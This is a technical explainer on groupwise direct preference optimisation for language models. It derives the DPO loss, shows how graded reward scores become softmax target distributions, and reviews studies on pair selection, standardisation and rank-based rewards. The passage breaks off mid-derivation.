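# Groupwise Direct Preference Optimisation with Graded Reward Scores

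## Pairwise DPO and what it loses when outputs have scores

Groupwise direct preference optimisation trains a language model on outputs with numerical scores. For each prompt, the model produces several candidate outputs and a scorer gives each one a score. A formula then converts the scores in a small group of candidates into shares that add up to one, with larger shares for higher scores. Training moves the model's relative preferences among those candidates towards these shares. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* to train models that write short descriptions of people from their search and click histories.

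The original method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a separate reward model to people's choices, then repeatedly generates outputs from the language model, scores them and adjusts the model. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the loop. In their tests on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models whose makers still used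 DPO, though he regards it as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

### The objective behind DPO

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible output y a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy, π(y|x), is the model being trained, viewed as this probability distribution. The reference model, π_ref(y|x), is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The reward score, r(x, y), is the number a scorer gives output y.

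The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every output and positive otherwise.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best on this sum:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

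The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could move to outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy has a closed form, and it takes only a little algebra to find. Dividing the sum by β and changing its sign turns the problem into minimising the average of

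log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

which is the same as the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]. This would be a KL divergence if the expression under the fraction bar were a probability distribution. It isn't, since it does not add up to one over all outputs, but dividing it by its own total, Z(x), makes it one. The quantity to minimise then becomes a KL divergence minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

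π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by an exponential of that output's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every text the model could write.

### From the objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues got rid of Z(x) by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

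r(x, y) = β · log[π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

If we replace the optimal policy with the current one, the logarithm in the first term becomes the log-ratio Δ(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive for outputs that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The reward for which a policy would be optimal is β times its log-ratio, plus a constant that is the same for all outputs to a given prompt.

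The constant drops out as soon as one compares two outputs. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers output 1 to output 2 at exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This equals sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the rewards counts, so β · log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a probability in terms of log-ratios, and the pairwise DPO loss is its negative logarithm:

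loss = −log sigmoid(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After some steps, the log-probability of the preferred output has risen from −44 to −42 and that of the rejected output has fallen from −50 to −51. The log-ratios are now +2 and −1, their difference times β is 0.3, the sigmoid gives 0.574 and the loss is 0.554.

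The gradient of this loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down, in proportion to a weight equal to one minus the sigmoid, here 0.426. The weight is above one half for pairs the policy still orders wrongly, while pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Even with it, the preferred output may not become more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so, as Lambert points out, it can fall while both outputs lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses it faster.

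### Four scores, one pair

The derivation assumes that the data consist of choices, and that judges' choices vary. If two outputs are almost equally good, judges will split nearly evenly and both orders will appear in the data, so how often each order appears reflects the strength of the preference. The average loss will then be lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the true difference in reward.

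Now suppose a scorer supplies numbers instead. A prompt has four outputs, with these scores:

| Output | Reward score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.55 |
| D | 0.30 |

With these scores as rewards, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges would choose A over B about 51% of the time and A over D about 62% of the time. Under the optimal policy, β times the log-ratio should be 0.05 higher for A than for B, 0.25 higher than for C and 0.50 higher than for D.

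Pairwise DPO trains on two of the four outputs, say A and D, with A labelled as preferred. It discards B, C and the 0.50. Because the label is now fixed rather than random, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios of A and D grows, and it has no minimum at any finite gap. Another prompt with scores of 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53 would yield a training example of the same form, with the same starting loss and initial weight, even though its outputs' scores barely differ.

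Omitting B matters most because B is nearly as good as A. The pairwise loss contains no term for B, so B's probability changes only as a side effect of changes to A and D. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the general point that the DPO objective has no explicit gradient to raise the probability of high-reward outputs missing from the comparisons, however well one minimises the loss.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, object on the same grounds to pruning scored data down to pairs. They add that collecting scores takes fewer evaluations. Scoring K outputs takes K, whereas comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2, which is 6 for four outputs and 28 for eight. Their own loss, InfoNCA, accepts any number of scored outputs and, like the groupwise loss, uses a softmax of the scores as its target. With two outputs,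 in the limit as the temperature approaches zero, it equals the pairwise DPO loss and no longer depends on how far apart the two scores are.

Training on all six pairs from the four outputs brings back B and C, but it treats the preference for A over B (a score gap of 0.05) the same as the preference for A over D. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of DPO for complete rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. This version uses the order of all four outputs but not the gaps between their scores. Some pairwise losses do use the score gap, by requiring a larger margin where the gap is larger.

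### The usual recipe

Using a pairwise loss with a pool of scored outputs requires choosing which two to keep. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier practice of pairing the best output with a random one from the rest. It is now more common to pair the highest-scored output with the lowest-scored one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) does this and cites earlier work that found significant gains with as few as five samples per prompt.

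The argument for the recipe is that a scorer's mistakes are less likely to reverse a wide gap than a narrow one. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tests this on image generators. ImageReward, an automatic scorer, rated four images per prompt, and the researchers ran DPO on the pairs with the widest gaps, on those with the narrowest gaps, or on all six pairs. Training was fastest and the final result best with the widest gaps. The model improved slowly with the narrowest gaps, and using all six pairs gave results in between. Adding pairs can therefore make results worse if many of them record differences that are mostly noise. Any method that brings the middle candidates back in without regard to how far apart they are runs this risk.

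This recipe is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model family, describes sampling several responses per prompt, scoring them with the open model gpt-oss-120b and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety data, they required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer a certain length. The scores are used to select the pairs, but the loss does not use them, so a pair that barely meets the threshold is treated the same in training as one with a gap of 6.

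### What happens with more samples

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether drawing more samples gives better results, as it should if the best of two hundred usually beats the best of five. The experiments used four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the researchers first fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, and the ready-made Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The prompts came from the UltraFeedback dataset and the scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The researchers evaluated the results on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, mainly by length-controlled win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons a model wins against a baseline model's answers, corrected for the advantage of longer answers.

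For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the highest-scored output with the lowest gave a win rate of 45.23 with 5 samples per prompt and 46.88 with 20. The win rate then fell to 42.98 with 60 samples and 42.01 with 400, about three points lower than with 5.

To find out why, they sampled 200 outputs per prompt and marked seven points on each prompt's distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean μ, and the outputs nearest to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of the mean. These points make 21 pairs, each of which defines a dataset. They trained each of the four models on every dataset, 84 runs in all. The table gives the length-controlled win rates for the pairings that matter most, with the preferred output named first.

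| Model | Before DPO | Highest / lowest of 5 | Highest / lowest of 200 | Highest / μ − 2σ, of 200 | μ + 2σ / μ − 2σ, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 7.50 | 16.58 | 16.82 | 19.07 | 19.45 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, fine-tuned | 6.90 | 16.03 | 15.86 | 19.59 | 18.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 45.23 | 43.11 | 48.12 | 48.18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63 | 30.96 | 33.49 | 34.23 | 32.62 |

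The usual recipe does not reliably improve with more samples, but it does not always get worse either. Between 5 and 200 samples, it loses two points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stays about level on the two fine-tuned base models and gains two and a half points on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where Xiao and colleagues saw a small improvement before an eventual drop. Mistral-7B-Instruct was also the only model they trained with β = 0.1 instead of 0.01, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the setting made the difference.

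The result for the rejected output is firmer, since moving it from the lowest score up to μ − 2σ, while keeping the highest-scored output as the preferred one, helped all four models by between 0.7 and 5 points. If scores follow a normal curve, only four or five outputs in 200 lie below μ − 2σ, so the improvement comes from skipping just those few. For the preferred output, Xiao and colleagues recommend either the highest-scored one or the one at μ + 2σ, and they report that pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ works best in most cases. That pairing is the best of the 21 pairings for both Llama models. For both Mistral models, the highest-scored output does better as the preferred one, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct the μ + 2σ pairing does worse than the usual recipe.

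Narrow gaps did badly here too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of only 25.94, little better than before training, when it was trained to prefer the highest-scored output to the one at μ + 2σ. With the rejected output fixed at μ − 2σ, the win rate rose from 29.58 to 48.18 as the preferred output moved up from μ − σ to μ + 2σ, and then levelled off, so the widest gap available was not the most effective.

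Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting. They tracked training loss for six pairings, and pairing the highest-scored output with the lowest gave the lowest loss but not the best model. They also argue that the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and that a large enough difference saturates the sigmoid, leaving the model little to learn from the pair. This argument is loose because it puts the scorer's rewards inside the sigmoid, where the DPO loss has only log-ratios, which start at zero whatever the scores are. A plausible explanation is that the worst of several hundred outputs is so unusual that the policy can quickly learn to tell it apart without learning much about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. The loss curves are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

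As a simpler alternative to locating μ − 2σ, they suggest using the lowest-scored of five randomly chosen outputs as the rejected one and the highest-scored of the whole pool as the preferred one. The lowest of five normal draws is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, so it only roughly approximates μ − 2σ. But with the highest-scored output as preferred, the win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardly changes between a rejected output at μ − 2σ (48.12) and one at the mean (47.69). With the simpler rule, performance rose from 5 to 200 samples on all four models, apart from a slight drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. It also rose with a different reward model, Skywork.

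The measured gain from extra sampling depends on the baseline. With 400 samples and the rejected output at μ − 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.09, seven points above the usual recipe at the same pool size and four above Xiao and colleagues' own run with five samples. But this is less than a point above the 48.2 they quote from earlier work that applied DPO to the same model with five samples.

These findings apply only partly to the groupwise method. Choi and colleagues sample eight candidates per prompt, and the lowest of eight normal draws lies on average about 1.4σ below the mean, well short of the region where Xiao and colleagues found problems. At that pool size, avoiding extreme outputs is a weak reason to give up pairs. A better reason is that a pair leaves out the other six candidates and the size of every score gap.

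## Turning a group of scored outputs into a target distribution

Groupwise DPO assigns each candidate in a group a share of the target distribution, q. It computes these shares from the candidates' scores alone, without using the policy.

### From a prompt to a group of scores

Choi and colleagues sample n = 8 candidates per prompt from the model they are about to train. They draw tokens at random because always taking the most probable token would produce the same text eight times. A temperature of 0.9 makes the token probabilities slightly more peaked than the model's own, and a top-p of 0.9 limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability.

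Each candidate then gets a score, which can come from a reward model, a program that checks answers or, as for part of the persona reward, another language model acting as a judge. Scores can also come from comparisons. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, used a Llama-3.3-70B judge to compare jokes two at a time and converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, for 24 jokes per prompt.

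One computation of the loss uses a group of four of the eight candidates, so G = 4. All the steps below take place within that group.

### A worked example

Let μ be the mean of the group's scores and σ their standard deviation. The two formulas are

standardised reward = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

q = exp(standardised reward) / (sum of exp(standardised reward) over the group)

The second formula is the softmax. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

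Suppose the four candidates score 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.60, and the deviations from it are 0.20, 0.10, 0 and −0.30. The squared deviations average 0.035, so σ is about 0.187.

| Candidate | Reward score | Standardised reward | Exponential | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 2.91 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

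The ratio between two candidates' shares depends only on the gap between their standardised rewards. A candidate that leads another by one standard deviation gets a share e times as large, or about 2.7 times. Candidate 1 leads candidate 2 by 0.53 standard deviations, so its share is 1.7 times as large.

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of candidates, G. The sample version divides by G − 1, which makes σ larger and the target flatter, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.05. Choi and colleagues do not specify which version they use or the value of ε.

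No candidate's share reaches zero, so Choi and colleagues discard outputs that do not follow the required format instead of giving them a low default score. A very low score also changes the other candidates' shares. If candidate 4 scored 0 instead of 0.30, its own share would hardly change, but σ would grow from 0.19 to 0.31 and the target would become 0.43, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.03. Candidate 1 would lose share to candidate 3 even though neither score had changed.

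### What the shares mean

The softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one, and Chen and colleagues show in their derivation of InfoNCA that these numbers also have a probabilistic meaning. If one candidate is drawn from the optimal policy and the other G − 1 from the reference model, and all G are then shuffled, the softmax gives the probability that candidate i is the one from the optimal policy.

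By Bayes' rule, the answer is proportional to the probability of candidate i under the optimal policy times the probability of all the others under the reference model. Dividing by the probability of the whole group under the reference model leaves π⋆(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x). By the formula for the optimal policy, this ratio is proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where α, the target temperature, takes the place of the penalty coefficient. Normalising over the group gives

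qᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

InfoNCA uses this formula with one α for all prompts. Apart from ε, a softmax of standardised rewards is the InfoNCA target with α set to the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so only the division affects q.

In terms of the objective behind DPO, the penalty for leaving the reference model is now weaker for groups whose scores are close together and stronger for groups whose scores are far apart. The target is therefore about as far from the reference model on a prompt whose candidates have nearly equal scores as on one whose candidates' scores differ greatly.

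### What survives the division

Standardising removes the scorer's units, so scores with the same relative spacing lead to the same target whether they are out of 1, 10 or 100, and whether the judge is harsh or lenient on that prompt. This helps when a dataset mixes scorers or tasks.

Standardising the scores also removes the absolute size of the gaps between them. The scores 0.562, 0.561, 0.560 and 0.557 are spaced like those in the worked example, but the gaps are one hundredth the size. If ε is negligible, q is again 0.50, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.03. The first section's criticism of pairwise DPO, that it treats a narrow win like a wide one, therefore still applies between groups, although q does reflect the relative sizes of the gaps within a group.

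Standardising the G scores in a group removes their level and scale, so how much graded information remains depends on G. With four scores, it takes two numbers to describe their relative spacing, and with three it takes one. With two scores, only their order remains.

With two candidates whose scores differ by d, each score lies d/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is also d/2. The standardised rewards are therefore always +1 and −1, and q is always 0.88 and 0.12. Groupwise DPO then reduces to pairwise DPO with a softened label, where the target for every pair is a gap of 2 between the two log-ratios after multiplication by β. Using the sample standard deviation changes the standardised rewards to ±0.71 and q to 0.80 and 0.20, but these values don't depend on d either.

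Researchers have noticed the same collapse in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. GRPO also standardises scores within a group, but it weights each candidate's update directly by the standardised reward and samples new outputs from the current policy during training. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about dividing by the standard deviation.

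*GDPO* (2026) partly solves this problem when the score is a sum of several rewards. Standardising the totals makes the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) identical. GDPO instead standardises each reward before adding, which turns the first pair into ±0.71 and the second into ±1.41, so a candidate that scores higher on two rewards gets a stronger signal than one that scores higher on only one.

### How much one candidate can get

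The division also limits how far a single outstanding candidate can dominate. Let t be the standardised reward of the top candidate. The others must then sum to −t, because standardised rewards add up to zero. The exponential function curves upwards, so the sum of the others' exponentials is smallest when they are all equal, at −t/(G − 1). For a given t, that arrangement gives the top candidate its largest share:

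q(top) = 1 / (1 + (G − 1) · exp(−t · G/(G − 1)))

This share grows with t, but t has a ceiling. The squares of the standardised rewards add up to G, and those of the other candidates contribute at least t²/(G − 1), so t cannot exceed √(G − 1). It reaches that value in the same arrangement, with one candidate ahead and all the rest tied. Substituting it gives the cap:

largest possible q = 1 / (1 + (G − 1) · exp(−G/√(G − 1)))

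For G = 4, the exponent is −2.31 and the cap is 0.77, which leaves about 0.08 for each of the other three. These values are the same whether the winner leads by 0.01 or 0.9. The cap changes little with group size. It is 0.88 for two candidates, 0.75 for eight and 0.81 for sixteen.

A group of three equally good candidates and one poor one produces a much flatter target, with probability 0.32 on each good candidate and 0.03 on the poor one. The target's sharpness therefore varies across groups with the pattern of the scores, but not with their size.

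### When the scores are equal

If all four scores are the same, every deviation is zero. The constant ε prevents division by zero, so all standardised rewards are zero and q is 0.25 for each candidate. An untrained policy matches this target because all its log-ratios are zero, so the group has no effect at first. If later training makes the log-ratios differ, the group pushes them back towards equality. Groupwise DPO therefore uses equal scores to train the policy not to prefer any of these candidates over the others more than the reference model does.

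In GRPO, a group whose outputs all have the same score contributes no reward signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes a training procedure that discards these groups. With eight outputs per prompt, easy prompts contributed to 5.26 training steps per run on average, while a set of hard prompts, on which all eight attempts often failed, contributed to 2.14.

The uniform target is fragile, however. If one of the four scores rises from 0.600 to 0.601 and ε is very small, the target jumps from 0.25 each to 0.77 for that candidate and 0.08 for each of the others. A judge that scores one candidate marginally above an otherwise tied group therefore produces the most lopsided target the method allows.

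### When the gaps are mostly noise

A tiny difference in score may reflect a real difference in quality or just scorer error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as true quality plus noise. The variance within a group is then roughly the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise, and standardising rescales the total to one, however much of it is noise. If a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise makes up only about 1% of the variance in the worked example. But four equally good candidates would also receive slightly different scores by chance, and standardising would turn those differences into a target about as decisive as the one in the example.

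*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's GRPO update. For a given level of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

Li and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 real user prompts, using scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. Leaving out the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6. It also raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a model as judge, from 61.1 to 68.1. The division made little difference on mathematics, where correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0.

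The contrast arises because fractional scores can have a standard deviation close to zero, while for right-or-wrong scores in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, it lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, describes an extreme case where a suggestion's score is the share of 40 respondents who named it. If only one suggestion in the group has any support, a single vote gives it the same standardised reward as 40 votes would. One training run with such averaged scores diverged. Another, which controlled output length, went well, and dividing by each group's standard deviation helped in that run. The researchers conclude that the fortyfold amplification is a worst case, not the typical outcome.

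In image generation, the damage can be visible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that reward models give very similar scores to images generated from the same prompt. Under GRPO, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another. They attribute this to "illusory advantage", in which small gaps between scores look large after division by a small standard deviation. Instead, they had a model compare the images in pairs and used each image's win rate within the group as its score. This raised the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%. But it changed both the scorer and the scale of the scores, so the gain does not show how much harm the division alone had done.

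*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation, arguing that it acts as an adaptive step size. On two sets of maths problems, it reports that the gains were most consistent in the middle of training, especially on harder prompts, while noisy gradients could mute them early on. These tasks have reliable scores, so the finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' view that standardising helps when the scorer is accurate and hurts when scores are noisy and close together.

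All of this evidence comes from GRPO, and it only partly carries over to groupwise DPO. Both methods standardise the rewards, so the amplification occurs in both. But groupwise DPO uses a softmax to turn the standardised rewards into a target distribution, which the policy can reach and then stop changing, whereas GRPO keeps pushing the policy towards higher-scoring outputs for as long as the candidates' scores differ.

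One easy remedy is to drop the division, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed for GRPO. In groupwise DPO, that would leave raw scores in the softmax, and the worked example would give an almost flat target of 0.30, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.18. Anyone who drops the division therefore has to choose a temperature to replace it.

The other remedy is to set a minimum value, or floor, for the divisor. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) divides by the standard deviation or by 1, whichever is larger. The floor has to suit the scale of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with a floor of 1 they would always be divided by 1, which changes nothing. With a floor of 0.1, the worked example would keep its target, while the group with gaps one hundredth the size would get 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. A large ε would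 have a similar but more gradual effect.

### Raw scores, standardised scores or ranks

A more radical option is to ignore the gaps between scores and use only the candidates' order. The table compares the main choices on the worked example and its miniature version.

| Preparation of the scores | q for 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | q for 0.562, 0.561, 0.560, 0.557 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, temperature 1 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.25, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
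| Raw, temperature 0.1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.09, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 |
| Standardised | 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 |
| Evenly spaced ranks, standardised | 0.61, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 |
| Evenly spaced ranks from 2 to −2 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 |

Only a fixed temperature distinguishes the two groups, but it assumes that the scorer's scale means the same thing on every prompt, and the temperature has to be tuned to that scale. Standardising relies on the relative spacing of scores within a group but not on the size of the gaps, and ranking relies on neither.

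Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* for using the ranks of outputs rather than their reward scores. Developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons, which the paper argues makes the models good at identifying the better of two outputs but poor at measuring how much better it is. Their method, group ordinal policy optimisation, is GRPO with the standardised rewards replaced by evenly spaced numbers, from 2 for the best output to −2 for the worst.

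They illustrate the difference between standardised rewards and ranks with five rewards: 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0. Standardising gives 1.71 for the first and keeps the middle three close together, at −0.20, −0.26 and −0.33. The ranks are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A softmax over the standardised rewards would give the candidates with rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09, while a softmax over the ranks would give them 0.23 and 0.03.

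Using ranks stops one extreme score from squeezing the differences among the rest, but it also enlarges near-ties into full steps. If the scorer cannot reliably distinguish 0.1 from −0.1, the order of the two is noise. The argument about training is also weaker than it seems, because the size of a reward difference does have a meaning in the Bradley–Terry model. Whether to discard that size depends on how well calibrated the particular reward model is.

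GOPO's experiments compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight outputs per prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. After the same number of training steps, the 8-billion model trained on ranks had a win rate between 52% and 61% on summarising Reddit posts. On open-ended chat, its win rate was between 46% and 59%, and was below 50% in five of the 24 comparisons. For all three sizes, the rank-trained model reached GRPO's final validation reward on summarisation in about half the steps.

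Larger updates could explain much of this speed. With eight candidates, the squares of GOPO's numbers average 1.71, against exactly 1 for standardised rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the gradient and moves the policy away from the reference model faster. Their own summarisation runs show how closely the two effects coincide:

| Model | Total steps | Step at which GOPO matched GRPO's final reward | Step at which GOPO matched GRPO's final KL divergence | Win rate of that reward-matched GOPO model against the final GRPO model |
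|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 500 | 250 | 275 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 250 | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 100 | 100 | 52% |

When the rank-trained model had moved about as far from the reference model as GRPO's final model, its reward was about the same and the judge rated it about as highly. On this task, ranks seem to have moved the policy along much the same path in fewer steps. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate would help separate the effect of the ranks from that of the larger updates. In groupwise DPO, the effect of the ranks would be confounded with that of a sharper target, which gives the best candidate a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.61, so a fair test would standardise the ranks first.

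Ranks can also supplement scores instead of replacing them. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses ranks alone for open-ended tasks, where a reward model's scores may drift. For tasks with a checkable answer, it keeps the right-or-wrong score and adds a small adjustment for rank, which separates candidates that would otherwise tie.

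## The groupwise loss and its gradient

The target distribution q depends only on the scores. Groupwise DPO uses the policy to compute a second distribution over the same candidates, and the loss measures how far apart the two distributions are.

### The predicted distribution and the loss

Groupwise DPO multiplies each candidate's log-ratio Δᵢ by the sharpness parameter β and applies a softmax over the group, which gives the predicted distribution p:

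pᵢ = exp(βΔᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βΔⱼ)

Each candidate's p reflects only what has changed since training began, so it is not the policy's probability of writing that candidate. In a group of four, every candidate starts at p = 0.25, even if the reference model is a million times more likely to write one than another.

The loss is the cross-entropy of q and p:

loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ · log pᵢ

Choi and colleagues add a small penalty on the average absolute log-ratio, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

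In the worked example, with scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, the cross-entropy starts at log 4, or 1.386, and cannot fall below the entropy of q, which is 1.125. The difference of 0.261 is the initial KL divergence of q from p, which training can remove. Only the KL divergence reaches zero when the two distributions match, although Chen and colleagues write that the InfoNCA loss does. A training curve can therefore level off well above zero even when training has succeeded.

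### The gradient

Putting the formula for p into the loss, and using the fact that the target shares add up to one, gives

loss = log Σⱼ exp(βΔⱼ) − β · Σᵢ qᵢΔᵢ

A small increase in Δᵢ raises the first term by βpᵢ times that increase and the second by βqᵢ times it. The gradient is therefore

∂loss/∂Δᵢ = β(pᵢ − qᵢ)

*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for InfoNCA with β = 1. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-ratio of any candidate whose predicted share is below its target share and lowers the others. The table shows this for the worked example at the start and at a later point, with β = 0.5 and log-ratios of 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and −2.0.

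| Candidate | Reward score | q | p at the start | p − q at the start | p later | p − q later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.398 | −0.102 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.293 | 0.250 | −0.043 | 0.295 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.172 | 0.250 | +0.078 | 0.218 | +0.047 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.250 | +0.215 | 0.089 | +0.054 |

At the start, the loss pushes the top two candidates up and the bottom two down, in proportion to how far q is from 0.25. At the later point, candidate 2 has reached its target share, so the loss barely moves it, while candidate 1 is still below its target.

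Candidate 3 goes down even though its score is exactly the group's mean. A candidate rises at the start only if the exponential of its standardised reward is above the group's average exponential, which here is 1.46. That takes a standardised reward of at least 0.375, or a raw score of about 0.67. GRPO weights candidates by the standardised reward itself, which gives weights of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, so it would not push on candidate 3 and would push hardest on candidate 4. Groupwise DPO pushes hardest on candidate 1 because the softmax shifts the emphasis to the top of the group.

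For the model's parameters, the gradient is a weighted sum:

gradient = β · Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

The reference model is frozen, so it adds no gradient term. Without pᵢ, the update would be ordinary imitation of the candidates weighted by q, and even candidate 4 would become likelier. Subtracting the target from the prediction makes the weights sum to zero, so the loss always raises some candidates relative to others. Each weight describes only the direct effect on its own candidate. Because the candidates share parameters, and often long stretches of text, changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of the rest.

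The loss has its only minimum where p equals q. Gupta and colleagues object to stopping there, suggesting that the best policy may need its log-probabilities, not its log-ratios, to match the target. But without the reference model in the formula, two candidates with equal scores would have to become equally probable, however rare one was before training. That conflicts with the objective behind DPO, which penalises departures from the reference model. When Chen and colleagues left the reference model out of InfoNCA, their Mistral-7B model scored 4.65 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions that GPT-4 grades, compared with 7.63 with log-ratios and 6.45 before training. Adding a supervised learning term raised the score of the version without the reference model to 7.15.

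### Why the loss leads to the optimal policy

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from the guessing task used to interpret q, which is to identify which one of K candidates came from the optimal policy. Someone who knows the scores can do no better at this task than to use q.

Now suppose the guesser knows only the current policy and treats it as the optimal one. The same use of Bayes' rule gives candidate i a probability proportional to π(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x). Normalising over the group gives the predicted distribution with β = 1. Training the policy to improve these guesses therefore brings it closer to the optimal policy.

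The derivation turns this idea into a loss that needs no samples from the optimal policy:

1. A good guesser gives the right answer a high probability. On average over many groups, the log-probability of the right answer is highest when the guess equals q in every group.
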